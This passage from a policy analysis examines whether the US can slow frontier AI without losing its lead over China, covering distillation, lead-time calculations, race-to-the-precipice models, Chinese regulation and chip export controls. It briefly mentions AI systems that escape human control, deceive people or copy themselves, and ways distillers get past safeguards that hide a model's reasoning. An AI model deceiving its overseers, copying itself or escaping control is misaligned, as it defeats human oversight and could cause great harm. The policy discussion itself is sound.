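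This is the best evidence so far that Chinese progress depends on access to American models, but it comes from a few anonymous sources and covers only a few weeks. On 19 November an American rule also began to restrict the computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad. Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to at least 12 if it loses that computing power entirely. It will therefore be hard to separate the effects of the two measures by comparing Chinese progress before and after November. Zhipu's delay, however, began before the rule could have had much effect.

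In July, ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, told staff that the company would not distil other companies' models and acknowledged that it was falling behind as a result. AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap* cites a report that he wanted to avoid angering the White House, but he also argued that imitation could only help ByteDance catch up, not overtake its rivals. ByteDance can accept falling behind because it earns money elsewhere. According to Interconnected, large technology companies can also train on data from their other businesses, whereas independent developers such as Moonshot lack this data and rely more on distillation. Cutting off distillation would therefore slow some Chinese companies much more than others, and the large companies might take the lead in China.

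The safeguards may also weaken with time. Resellers offer access to Claude through foreign intermediaries, and some sell their customers' conversations as training data. Researchers have trained models to reconstruct plausible reasoning from a question, its answer and a short summary. Hiding a model's reasoning also does little to stop others from copying its programming skill, because when the model edits files and runs tests on a customer's computer, the customer can see every action and the tests show whether the code works. ChinaTalk thinks programming is where Chinese developers have benefited most from following American ones. It is also among the skills that most worry supporters of a slowdown, because AI research consists largely of programming.

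### Limits on inputs and delays to releases

ChinaTalk applies this evidence to two kinds of American slowdown. Limiting inputs would reduce the United States' lead, but waiting longer before release might leave the real lead intact or even increase it.

Input limits would shorten the American lead less than one might expect because each step in capability requires several times more compute than the last. Suppose a rule halved American compute, from 16 times China's to eight times. At 3.25 months per doubling, the lead from compute alone would fall from 13 months to just under ten. If distillation still let China close half of that lead, the observed lead would fall from 6.5 months to about 4.9. The lead would shrink only once as long as American compute kept growing at its former rate. A cap that stopped that growth would shorten the lead by another 3.25 months, before accounting for distillation,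 each time China doubled its compute.

The loss from limiting automated AI research is harder to estimate. Ho wrote in April that AI's contribution to research was perhaps noticeable but not "game-changing", and he expected that to change within a few years. Companies with more compute could then run more automated researchers and pull further ahead, so the United States would give up an advantage that grows each year.

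If US developers delay releasing a model, Chinese developers that train on its outputs have to wait too. When Anthropic released a new model during one of MiniMax's distillation campaigns, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours, according to CNAS. Evidently MiniMax valued the newest model much more than the previous one.

In the table's example, an American developer finishes each model seven months before its Chinese rival. It used to release each model at once, but must now hold it for three months. The rival releases its models as soon as it finishes them.

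| How far the rival's timing depends on American releases | Gap between finished models | Gap between released models |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 7 months | 4 months |
| By half | 8.5 months | 5.5 months |
| Entirely | 10 months | 7 months |

The American developer's lead in what it has built never shrinks, and it grows if the rival depends on the developer at all. But the developer loses its advantage with customers unless the rival depends on it completely. For this to work, all the leading American developers would have to wait together, since Moonshot has already shown that a distiller can switch to another supplier. They would also have to keep resellers out of any early access they give to selected partners.

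### How long would the lead last?

Whether a slower rate of progress would cost the United States its lead can be worked out from three numbers. Let L be the lead in months, u the American pace as a share of its normal pace, and s the share of China's pace that depends on America's. China then moves at (1 − s) + su, and the lead disappears after

L / ((1 − s)(1 − u)) months

Suppose, for illustration, that the United States leads China by seven months and slows to half pace. If China keeps its full pace, it catches up in 14 months. If half of China's pace depends on the American pace, China slows to three-quarters pace and catches up in 28 months.

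| Share of China's pace that depends on America's | China's pace | Lead lasts | Total American delay by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 14 months | 7 months |
| A quarter | 87.5% | 19 months | 9 months |
| Half | 75% | 28 months | 14 months |
| Three-quarters | 62.5% | 56 months | 28 months |
| All | 50% | indefinitely | no limit |

The last column is the lead divided by (1 − s), and it stays the same however sharply the United States slows down. At three-quarters pace, the lead would last twice as long as at half pace, but each month would add half as much delay. Amodei's limit, a delay no longer than the lead, is the first row of the table. If half of China's pace is borrowed, a seven-month lead allows 14 months of delay, within the extra year or two he hopes for.

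The Institute for Progress estimated how many months distillation recovers, not s, so anyone using its figure to work out s has to assume how that number changes when the leader slows down. If distillation always recovers half of the gap that compute would create, then s is one half. If it always recovers 6.5 months, China keeps advancing at full speed and draws level after the United States has spent 13 months at half pace. China would then have nothing more advanced to copy, and could overtake only once its own unaided work caught up. That work started 13 months behind, so with the United States at half pace, catching up takes 26 months on either assumption.

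Hindustan Times compares China to a water-skier towed by the United States, who can briefly move faster than the boat but never passes it. The comparison holds only if China cannot advance on its own. In the calculation above it can, and the date it overtakes the United States depends on how far behind it would be if it relied on its own progress alone.

Several kinds of evidence could narrow the range for s. The cleanest test would be to train the same Chinese model twice, with and without distilled data, but CNAS notes that analysts lack the model and the data, and that a full-scale test would cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Smaller experiments could at least show which skills transfer best. A cheaper approach is to watch release dates. s is high if Chinese releases slip by a similar amount after OpenAI or Anthropic holds back a model, and low if they stay on schedule. It would also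 help to compare ByteDance's results without distillation with those of companies that continued distilling, after adjusting for ByteDance's compute. Private tests should count most, because distilled models may do better on familiar tests than in general use.

### Reasons to expect China to keep going

The calculation treats s as fixed, but China could come to depend less on American work.

Chinese companies are good at using compute efficiently, which has clearly let them stay close to their American rivals with far less of it. Epoch estimates that DeepSeek trained R1 with about a tenth of the compute behind OpenAI's o1, although its figure for o1 is speculative. In November Zhipu said that a new design let a model with 750 billion parameters perform like models three or four times its size. Scarcity gives such companies a strong reason to look for savings. Ho doubts that this lets them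 innovate faster than the American companies, which can run more experiments, pay researchers more and adopt Chinese ideas once they are public. R1 also came after o1 had shown that reasoning models worked, so some of its savings came from following OpenAI's lead.

China's chip supply may grow. DeepSeek is moving its software to Huawei's chips, and Kyle Chan told a House committee in April 2026 that China was making an aggressive national effort to become self-sufficient in semiconductors. Ho thinks the gap in compute is unlikely to narrow much within two or three years but is much less sure about later. China would therefore still be short of chips during a one-year American slowdown, but it might not be during the slowdown of many years that Lifland and his colleagues think is needed for very low risk.

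The most troubling objection for supporters of a slowdown is that losing American help could make Chinese developers more independent. Distillation lets a company avoid building its own reinforcement learning systems, but without them it may struggle to invent anything new. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that China would "forever be a follower" unless it closed the gap between imitation and originality. If distillation became impossible, or American models stopped improving, more companies would have reason to follow ByteDance and do the expensive work themselves. They would fall behind at first, but after some years they might be harder to slow, and s would be lower than any measurement made today.

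American restrictions on distillation have already started this process, even without a US slowdown. How far it will go is uncertain, because original research takes money as well as determination. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* reports that China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic do.

### Where analysts disagree

Zach Stein-Perlman's *Cruxes on US lead for some domestic AI regulation* (2023) listed the factors that determine how much an American rule would slow the United States relative to other countries, and how bad that would be. He guessed that the government should avoid slowing the leading developers much, but said he might change his mind if foreign developers were further behind than he believed.

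He argued that the effect depends first on the kind of rule. In his view, incident reporting and clearer liability would hardly slow anyone, and limits on publishing research or sharing model weights would slow foreign developers more than American ones. Few dispute this, and the low compliance costs of today's disclosure rules support him. He was concerned about rules that hold back large training runs.

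He thought it "very unlikely" that China would voluntarily follow American regulation, and Beijing's response to Amodei suggests he was right. But China does delay its own companies when it sees a reason to. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment says in *China's Mythos Moment* that Chinese developers held back models for three to six months in 2023 while regulators worked out their first rules on generative AI. Most of the testing those rules still require is about political content. A serious cyberattack by an AI model could give Beijing its own reason to slow down, even without an agreement with Washington.

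How much American progress helps China was one of many items on his list, but it has since become the main point of disagreement. Amodei's limit on pacing does not account for Chinese developers slowing down too, whereas ChinaTalk's case for a unilateral slowdown depends on their doing so. Both agree that the United States should restrict chips and distillation, but these restrictions would slightly reduce the effect of an American slowdown on China. The better they work, the larger the American lead becomes and the less China's later progress depends on America's. Anthropic thinks closing both loopholes could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months, which would allow a delay of the same length even if China then borrowed nothing from American work.

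Stein-Perlman also asked how committed China would be to frontier AI with a given amount of compute. Chan thinks Chinese policymakers care more about efficient models, wide adoption and robots than about reaching the most advanced AI first. If so, China might not use an American slowdown to race ahead. David Sacks, formerly Trump's AI adviser, took the opposite view of the stakes, saying the United States was only six to nine months ahead and "every month counts".

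He also asked whether the United States would abandon its rules if its lead shrank, and whether it would need the lead time it used now later, when stronger regulation might be worth more. Neither question can be answered from the data. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Zilan Qian writes that she asked people in Washington how large a lead would make them comfortable with slowing down, and nobody had a clear figure. She concludes that the implicit answer is always a larger lead. An official who thinks this way would refuse to slow down with a lead of seven months, and probably with one of 14 months.

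## When does slowing one country reduce the danger?

Whether the United States should risk its lead over China depends on what it needs the lead for. One danger is loss of control, in which an AI system stops following human instructions and does great harm. The developer's nationality affects this danger only if some countries' developers are more careful than others. The other danger is that a rival state uses AI systems that work as intended to gain military or economic power.

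A country that leads in AI can slow down and use the time to work on safety, which helps against loss of control but shrinks its advantage over a rival. "China will build it anyway" is therefore a strong reply to someone who fears Chinese power, but a much weaker one to someone who fears that nobody can control the system, because an American system would be dangerous too.

### A calculation with invented numbers

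Suppose that only countries A and B can build a very powerful AI system, and that only the first such system matters. A has a 90% chance of being first, and its system would carry a 20% risk of disaster through loss of control. B is less careful, so its system would carry a 30% risk. The total risk is 0.9 × 20% + 0.1 × 30%, or 21%.

A now slows down and uses the time for safety work, which cuts its own risk to 15%. If p is A's new chance of being first, the total risk is

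15% × p + 30% × (1 − p) = 30% − 15% × p

This is below 21% as long as p is above 60%. If A's chance falls to 80%, the total falls to 18%, but if A's chance falls to 50%, the total rises to 22.5%. A's chance can fall this far because B is only somewhat more dangerous. If B's risk were 50%, A's chance would have to stay above 77%. If B were as careful as A was before the slowdown, any slowdown that made A safer would reduce the total, even if it made B the likely winner.

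So far the calculation counts only loss of control. To include A's fear of a rival, let h be how bad A considers a safe win by B, as a share of how bad a disaster would be. The table shows how much of its chance of winning A must keep for the same slowdown to be worthwhile.

| How bad a safe win by B would be for A | Chance of being first that A must keep |
|---|---|
| Not bad at all (h = 0) | 60% |
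| A tenth as bad as a disaster | 70% |
| A quarter as bad | 76% |
| Half as bad | 81% |
| As bad as a disaster (h = 1) | 85% |

Even in the last row, A should accept a slowdown that lowers its chance by less than five percentage points. Fear of the rival makes slowing harder to justify, but doesn't rule it out if A's own system is this dangerous.

The model leaves out harm short of disaster, such as cyberattacks and fraud, which a slowdown might reduce. It also leaves out the benefits that a slowdown would delay, such as new medicines. It treats A as a single party that wins or loses, although a government or company that controlled such a system might use it against A's own citizens. People in a third country might be unhappy whether A wins or loses.

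The most doubtful assumption is that only the first system matters. If both countries eventually build one, neither can stop the other, and the risks are independent (20% for A and 30% for B), the chance of at least one disaster is 1 − 0.8 × 0.7, or 44%. Reducing A's risk to 15% lowers this to 40.5%, whichever country finishes first. Being first matters for safety only if the first country can prevent the other's disaster or share what it has learned.

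### The case for keeping the lead

The Trump administration is most concerned about the rival's power. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in September 2026 that if China pulled away in AI, "nothing else would matter", according to Bloomberg's *US’ Bessent warns ‘nothing would matter’ if China wins the AI race*. On this view, even the large American defence budget could not protect the country. AP's *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* reports that Trump thinks winning would itself help address the risks of AI. House Speaker Mike Johnson accepts that some safety measures are needed but considers losing the lead a threat to national security.

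Trump also thinks loss of control is very unlikely. "The robots are not going to be taking over the world," he said in a call reported in The Straits Times' *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*. Suppose that A's risk is 2% and B's is 3%, that a slowdown would cut A's risk to 1.5%, and that a win by B would be as bad as a disaster. A must then keep its chance of winning above 89.5%, so it can give up less than half a percentage point. Given these beliefs, the administration's policy is reasonable. The dispute with Amodei is therefore largely about how likely loss of control is, and revising the estimate of the American lead would not settle it.

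In October, Trump named Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, to lead a "Super Intelligence Force" that has 120 days to review AI's risks and existing laws. Asianet Newsable's *Trump Names Jay Clayton AI Czar, Head Of 'Super Intelligence Force'* reports that Clayton opposes a pause while other countries continue developing AI. He thinks existing product-liability and consumer-protection laws can deal with harm from AI, and he cites aviation, where the government promoted the industry and safety together.

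Liability gives companies a reason to be careful, but no company can pay for damage worth more than everything it owns, and after a large enough disaster there may be no court to sue in. The aviation comparison also supports more regulation than Clayton wants. An American airliner needs a government certificate before it carries passengers, while AI developers need no such approval.

At a summit in Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump called AI "almost completely good" but with "some bad elements", according to Hürriyet Daily News' *‘US opposes globalist regulation of AI’* (2026). He still rejected international regulation in any form. This is hard to reconcile with a serious fear of losing control of AI, since an American lead cannot prevent an accident in a Chinese laboratory.

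Kyle Chan doubts that China is mainly racing to build the most advanced AI. In Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI "race"?* (2026), the former White House official David Edelman agrees and argues that the real power comes from spreading AI through the economy. If Edelman is right, the United States could slow its most advanced research and lose little power, provided its businesses kept adopting existing models. But he also thinks China has political and economic reasons to race, and its priorities could change if it saw a chance to take the lead.

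*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that officials might tolerate a double-digit chance of losing control of AI if the alternative was to lag behind a rival. An official who thinks defeat is as bad as disaster would prefer a 20% risk of disaster to certain defeat. Citizens who would suffer from the disaster might choose differently if they consider defeat less terrible.

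### Abiri's case against competitive deregulation

In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, the law professor Gilad Abiri (2025) judges deregulation by whether it improves national security and argues that it does not. He calls giving up safety rules to win the race the "Regulation Sacrifice". That policy makes sense only if a technological lead lasts, removing rules speeds up innovation, and the extra speed makes the country safer overall.

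Abiri argues that leads don't last, noting that the performance gap between American and Chinese models fell from 9% to 2% in 13 months. Such percentages are a poor measure, as explained earlier, and China's lag in months has been fairly steady. The steady lag supports a narrower version of his argument, that the United States may keep the best models but cannot keep a particular dangerous capability to itself for long.

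Abiri also argues that well-designed rules can help innovation by reducing uncertainty, and he credits environmental standards with encouraging electric cars. Much of the research he cites concerns environmental regulation, where companies usually have years to adapt, so it may not apply to AI developers that hold the lead for only weeks. If good rules don't slow companies down, they may still improve safety, but they won't provide the extra time that advocates of delay want.

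His strongest argument is that when each country removes its rules because it fears the others will, all of them become less safe. In the near term, he expects deregulation to leave countries more exposed to cyberattacks and mass disinformation. Later, capable models without safeguards could help small groups make biological weapons. In the long term, competition could push states to deploy systems they can't control.

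American models have already helped hostile users. The Conversation's *Trump backs unregulated AI to beat China* (2026) describes a September report in which Anthropic disclosed that foreign actors, including some in China, Russia and Iran, had used Claude for cyber and surveillance operations. Five of the report's case studies involved work that could support biological weapons. Rules requiring developers to prevent such misuse would protect Americans even if China regulated nothing, at least until attackers could get an equally capable foreign model without safeguards. Loss of control is different because American rules would not make a Chinese system easier to control.

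### Racing to the precipice

In the calculation above, each country's risk was fixed, but competition can change how much risk developers take. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman built a simple model of this in *Racing to the precipice* (2013). Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s wins, so taking precautions reduces a team's chance of winning. The winner's system succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

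Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity and plays the same role as h in the table above. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who succeeds, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The researchers then looked for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can do better by changing only its own.

The easiest case to follow is when every team knows every other team's capability. Suppose the strongest team leads the second by Δ and chooses safety s. The second team can win only by cutting its own safety below s − Δ, so winning is worth at most s − Δ to it, while losing is worth (1 − e)s. If s is no higher than Δ/e, the second team gains nothing by cutting its safety to win. The leader therefore chooses s = Δ/e, or complete safety if Δ/e exceeds 1. A larger lead or lower enmity (e) allows more caution.

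The table applies their formulas for the risk of disaster to races in which μ is 2. Capability then varies by up to 2 points, while giving up all precautions gains only 1.

| Race | Teams know nobody's capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

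The race is safer when teams are less hostile to one another. It is also safer when capability matters more than risk-taking, because a team then gains less by cutting corners. More teams usually make the race more dangerous. Surprisingly, information about the teams' capabilities also increases the risk. A team that knows it is weak has a reason to gamble, and a leader that sees a rival close behind has a reason to cut precautions.

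Armstrong and colleagues don't consider a safety law that binds only the leader, but its effects follow from their assumptions. Suppose A leads B by 0.3 and enmity is 1. Without a law, A chooses a safety level of 0.3, so the risk is 70%. If a law raises A's level to 0.5, B can win with a level just under 0.2, and the risk rises to about 80%. If the law requires complete safety, B can win with a level just under 0.7, and the risk falls to about 30%.

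A moderate rule on one country can thus be worse than no rule or a very strict one. The very strict rule reduces the danger because B can win without taking as many safety shortcuts. But it also means that B wins, which is better for people who fear loss of control and the worst result for people who fear B's power.

The model is too simple to predict the effect of an actual law. It assumes that the teams choose once, know exactly how precautions affect the race, and cannot negotiate. It also assumes that every team has the same level of enmity toward the others and that only the winner can cause a disaster. But the model shows that a law can increase the danger even if it makes the regulated country's own system safer.

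More recent work finds that information about rivals can help firms sustain restraint, because they need it to detect cheating. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change their speed at any time in response to each other, while safety improves at a steady rate. If the more advanced firm gets ahead of safety, both face a growing risk of a disaster that ends their profits. When firms can hide new capabilities for a while, restraint is harder to sustain, because a firm that cheats can build a larger lead before its rival responds. This differs from the case where firms choose their speed only once, in which information can make them more reckless.

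In this model, two equally advanced firms that start level with safety do better slowing together than racing together if the effective annual risk of disaster exceeds the extra profit growth from racing. Suppose racing makes both firms' profits grow by 20% a year, and safety advances half as fast as the racing firms. Keeping pace with safety then gives 10% growth, 10 percentage points less than racing, so slowing together is better if racing carries an effective risk above 10% a year. Each firm may still be tempted to race alone, and at intermediate risks both racing and slowing together can be stable. Because the firms count only their own lost profits, they will take risks that society would reject.

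### When the winner is the AI

Katja Grace, whose hypothetical arms-race game appeared earlier, argued in a 2023 essay for Time that AI differs from a classic arms race. In a classic race, one side can hope to get ahead and win. With AI, the winner may be the AI itself, in which case the country that hurries most may only hasten its own defeat. She compares this to a crowd on thin ice with riches on the far shore. Everyone could cross by stepping carefully, but one person sprints because he thinks he can sprint more carefully than his neighbour.

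Grace thinks that whether slowing down is best depends on how much safety the extra time provides, how far one side's precautions protect the others, how bad it is to finish second, and how rivals respond. She also separates the public's interests from those of the people building AI. Most people may not care whether Meta beats Microsoft, but the companies' researchers and investors do.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) concludes that a shared danger would not stop competitors from racing, however large the catastrophe. If the rival's system would destroy both sides, a country that holds back suffers the disaster anyway. The harm is then the same whether the country wins or loses, so only the advantage of winning affects its choice.

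This conclusion holds only if holding back does not make a disaster less likely, whereas in Grace's game it does. The disagreement is therefore mostly about whether one country holding back changes what the other builds.

In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) model two states that can each race or pause. A state that races accepts a 15% risk of disaster. Both states pause if they consider a disaster bad enough, and both race if they fear losing the race more. In between, each may prefer to pause, but only if it trusts the other to do the same. In another case, the leader pauses and the weaker state races because it sees a small chance to overtake.

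They argue that growing public concern is making a mutual pause more likely, but their evidence comes largely from surveys and open letters rather than from governments accepting a lower chance of winning. The paper has not been peer-reviewed, and two of its seven authors belong to the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence.

### Objections to slowing down

A delay may let compute accumulate and make later progress sudden. Suppose the compute available for training normally triples each year. If a rule bans larger training runs for two years while factories keep making chips, developers will have nine times as much compute when the ban ends. They might then make two years' progress in six months, leaving researchers little time to study each new model. A system that escaped control would also have more computers to run on.

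The danger is smaller if the rule also limits chip purchases or if the government relaxes it gradually. Developers would have less reason to buy chips they couldn't use, and they would still have to solve the engineering problems of larger training runs. Even a sudden catch-up wouldn't necessarily bring dangerous systems sooner than having no rule would, and safety researchers would have had two more years. A pre-release review avoids most of the problem because training continues. No government has tried a long ban on training, so nobody knows how sudden the catch-up would be after one.

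A rule may also add paperwork without reducing the danger. In the first calculation, if A's chance of being first falls from 90% to 80% but its system still carries a 20% risk, the total risk rises from 21% to 22%. The cost of compliance is a poor guide to whether a rule works, because a cheap test for a dangerous capability may reduce the danger more than a long report. Legislators can make rules more effective by requiring developers to act on test results, but only if the tests are good enough to justify the action. Grace's view that even clumsy regulation gains time answers the problem only in part, because the time helps only if somebody uses it to make AI safer.

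Safety rules may favour the largest companies, which can most easily afford lawyers and testers. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, accused Amodei of seeking "regulatory capture", meaning rules that protect the leading companies from newer rivals. Trump said strong regulation would bankrupt those leading companies. Both men doubted that the companies' safety warnings were sincere, but their objections conflict, because the same rule could hardly both protect the leading companies and bankrupt them.

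Lawmakers can exempt small developers until they build models above a certain size, as several existing laws and bills do, but an exemption that is too generous leaves some dangerous models uncovered. Having fewer competitors might also make the race safer, since adding teams usually raises the risk in Armstrong and colleagues' model. However, the remaining companies would have more power, so a rule could reduce the danger of losing control of AI while increasing the danger from whoever controls it.

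Sacks also argued that companies worried about their unreleased models could slow down without asking anyone's permission. But a company that slows down alone may lose its customers.

Finally, rivals may speed up when they see a chance to overtake. If B hurried and its risk rose from 30% to 40%, A's slowdown would reduce the total risk only if A kept its chance of finishing first above 76%, instead of 60%. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) suggests that racing makes opponents more likely to race, so American restraint might instead make China less likely to race. If B became more careful and its risk fell to 25%, A would need a chance above only 40%. Nobody has measured either effect.

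A rival that speeds up at first may still slow down later. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, even when both firms follow a strategy of restraint, the follower races to catch up while the leader waits. Both then pause if they are not too far ahead of safety. This would do little to reassure a government that fears the rival's power, because the government would have to give up its whole lead before learning whether the rival meant to stop.

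## What can constrain developers outside the regulated country?

Since August 2023, China has required a review before the public launch of a generative AI service, which no American law yet does. This contradicts a common argument against American safety rules, that Chinese developers face none. But the review mostly covers political and social harms, and companies can train models and use them internally without it.

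### What Chinese law already requires

Chinese AI regulation began with recommendation algorithms. Since March 2022, companies whose algorithms could sway public opinion or mobilise large groups have had to register them with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. The companies describe what the algorithm does and assess its risks themselves. They have ten working days after launch to register, so the requirement does not delay the launch.

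The rule for generative AI is stricter. A company must complete a security assessment and file it with the regulator before offering a service to the Chinese public. Although this is legally a filing, in practice the company waits until the regulator accepts it, so it works as a pre-release review. A technical standard first published in 2024 sets out the test. The company writes at least 2,000 questions covering 31 risks, and the model must answer at least 90% of a sample acceptably. The model must also refuse at least 95% of the questions it should refuse.

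The first risk in the standard is content that violates "core socialist values", such as calls to overthrow the state or split the country. The remaining risks concern discrimination, commercial law, individual rights, and errors in sensitive uses such as medicine. Companies are also supposed to watch for models that deceive people, copy themselves or help make biological weapons, but the standard includes no tests for these behaviors.

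| Chinese rule | Binding? | What it covers | Main concern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm registration (2022) | Yes | public services that rank or recommend content | public opinion, users' rights |
| Generative AI measures (2023) | Yes | generative services for the public in China | political and other unlawful content |
| Rules on human-like services (2026) | Yes | public services that imitate a person | emotional dependence, children |
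| AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 | No | all stages, including training | a wide range, including catastrophic risk |

China's rules on human-like AI services took effect on 15 July 2026. A December 2025 draft would have required companies to remind users to take a break after two hours and to have a human step in if a user talked about suicide. The South China Morning Post reported that ByteDance and Alibaba decided to disable their human-like custom agents before the deadline, so Chinese rules can lead companies to withdraw products.

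Catastrophic risk appears mainly in the AI Safety Governance Framework. Version 2.0, published in September 2025, discusses loss of human control and the misuse of AI for nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. The framework is guidance without penalties, and it matters mainly as a sign of what later standards might require.

China enforces its AI rules unevenly. Well-known developers register and wait, but many small ones ignore the rules. In the first stage of a 2025 campaign, the regulator acted against more than 3,500 AI products. The 2023 measures also exempt companies and research institutes that do not offer a service to the public in China, and do not mention publishing model weights. A Chinese company could therefore train a dangerous model, use it for AI research and sell access only abroad without filing anything.

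China has an office that can delay a release. It could add questions about weapons to the existing test faster than Congress could set up a comparable agency, though the test would still come after training.

### Chip export controls

Export controls on chips are the strongest means the United States has of constraining AI training inside China, because they work without the cooperation of the Chinese government or its companies. American companies design most of the best AI chips, and since October 2022 sellers have needed a licence to send the most advanced ones to China.

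In January 2026 the American government stopped refusing export licences by default for sales of Nvidia's H200 and similar chips to China, and began to decide case by case, according to Mondaq's *Administration Policies On Advanced AI Chips Codified, With Reverberations Across AI Ecosystem* (2026). By 11 May it had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, including 150,000 for Tencent, but none had shipped, Lau and colleagues report. Nvidia has since halted H200 shipments to China. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent blamed a "paucity" of orders on China's efforts to develop its own chips, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*. If he is right, the lack of shipments is partly China's choice and does not show that the controls worked.

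Smuggling is one way around the controls. Megaspeed, a Singapore-based data center company and a large Nvidia customer, faces allegations that it helped supply restricted chips to China. Commerce Department agents investigated the company for months, and the case went to the Justice Department in late 2025. The Commerce Department did not put Megaspeed on its trade blacklist until 23 November 2026. The think tank CNAS estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips into China in 2024, with a central estimate of 140,000. The wide range reflects how hard it is to track chips after delivery.

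Chinese companies that were not allowed to buy AI chips could rent computing time on them abroad, which was simpler and appeared to be legal. The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand, where data centers could sell this computing time, became some of the world's largest importers of the chips. The Commerce Department now says its 2023 rule already prohibited some of these rentals, which surprised many companies.

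The rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 directly covers rented computing power. Sellers need a licence to supply advanced chips to a data center anywhere that provides Chinese companies with more than a set amount of computing power, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). The limit equals about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips, according to a calculation cited in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

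A limit of 750 H100s is low enough to prevent frontier training at a single site. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second, so 750 of them running at 40% of that speed would need more than ten years to perform 10²⁶ operations, the training-run size at which the proposed FRONTIER Act would start to apply. Linked data centers count as one under the limit, so a company can't escape it by spreading a training run across connected buildings.

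A Chinese company could still rent a little less than the limit from each of several unconnected data centers. This would suit small experiments and running finished models. The rule also exempts computing used only to recommend products or content. An inspector would have to check that chips rented to rank videos were never used to train a language model, which is difficult from outside.

The government relies on sellers to do much of the checking. They must find out who a data center's customers are and who owns them, and if the data center won't answer, the government presumes the seller knew about the Chinese customers. The rule can also apply to chips already installed abroad if their use changes, as The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains. Existing operators have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence, so the rule's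 full effect won't be visible before then.

### The year-end defense bill

Congress may soon write stricter controls into law. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* reported on 4 December that congressional leaders had agreed to attach three chip bills to the annual defense bill, which has passed every year for half a century. The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) describes support from both parties.

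| Bill | What it would do | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| AI OVERWATCH Act | block sales to China of Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips and restrict remote use of advanced chips | chips already in China |
| Chip Security Act | require location tracking or inventory checks for exported AI chips | shows where a chip is, but not what it computes |
| MATCH Act | press allies to stop selling chipmaking equipment to China, then impose American controls | depends on Dutch and Japanese companies complying |

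Eastland says the Blackwell ban would last at least 18 months, while Lau and colleagues describe the revised bill as a permanent ban. The final text had not come out when they wrote. Negotiators also softened the MATCH Act so that foreign companies could, with American permission, maintain restricted machines already in China.

The AI OVERWATCH Act limits the chips China can buy now, and a slowdown of one or two years depends mostly on that limit. A slowdown of many years would depend more on the MATCH Act, which would limit the chips China can make later.

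A former congressman argues in Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026) that export controls backfire. In 1998 he voted to treat commercial satellites as munitions under export rules. Foreign manufacturers responded by building satellites without American parts and advertising them as free of American rules. He expects the same with AI chips, and says Huawei shipped 572,000 AI chips in China in the first half of 2026, up from about 300,000 a year earlier. He gives no source for the figures, and the number of chips is a poor measure of their combined computing power.

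The satellite case is a fair warning, but European companies already knew how to build satellites, while Chinese chipmakers still need foreign machines. If American allies refused to join the controls, Chinese companies could buy those machines, and the result might be the same as with satellites. China was already trying to replace American chips before 2022, so the controls probably accelerated that effort but did not start it.

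Chip controls also don't make developers more careful. A Chinese company short of computing power might cut safety testing first, because testing uses chips that could otherwise improve the product.

### Keeping foreigners away from models

The United States can also restrict who uses its models. In January 2025, the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule placed export controls on the weights of the most advanced unpublished models. The government never enforced it, and the November 2026 rule formally removed those controls. For now, the main barrier is company policy. OpenAI blocked access to its models from China in July 2024, and in September 2025 Anthropic extended its own ban to majority Chinese-owned subsidiaries outside China.

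The government has kept other powers. It issued its order on Fable 5 through a letter to a single company. It also interprets the November rule broadly. According to Holland & Knight, a data center's sales to a non-Chinese customer could count as sales to China if that customer provides AI models to a Chinese company. A cloud provider would then need to know who its customers' customers are.

These restrictions make American models harder to use and distil, but they don't directly affect a foreign developer that trains a model with its own data and chips.

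### Using market access as leverage

A government with a large market can make foreign companies follow its rules as a condition of selling there. The legal scholar Anu Bradford named this the Brussels effect because companies around the world adopted European standards on matters such as privacy instead of making a separate product for Europe. The EU AI Act likewise applies to developers that offer a model in the EU, wherever they trained it.

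Market access gives a regulator less leverage to impose a delay than to impose other requirements, because a company can easily release a model later in one place than in another. Suppose a developer expects to earn $1 billion a year from a model, a fifth of it in a market that requires a three-month review. Holding the model back only in that market costs $50 million in sales. Holding it back worldwide costs $250 million, more than the $200 million the market brings in over a year, so the developer will release it on time everywhere else.

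Rules about how a model is trained spread easily to other countries, because all customers use the same trained model. A developer that wants European customers must train its model to meet European requirements or pay to train a second one. Conditions on market access therefore work better for spreading testing and documentation abroad than for slowing progress there.

The threat of losing market access doesn't constrain a developer that doesn't need the market. In January 2025, Italy's data protection authority ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italians' data. DeepSeek had told the authority that it didn't operate in Italy and that European law didn't apply to it. The app disappeared from Italian app stores, but anyone in Italy could still download the weights of DeepSeek's models.

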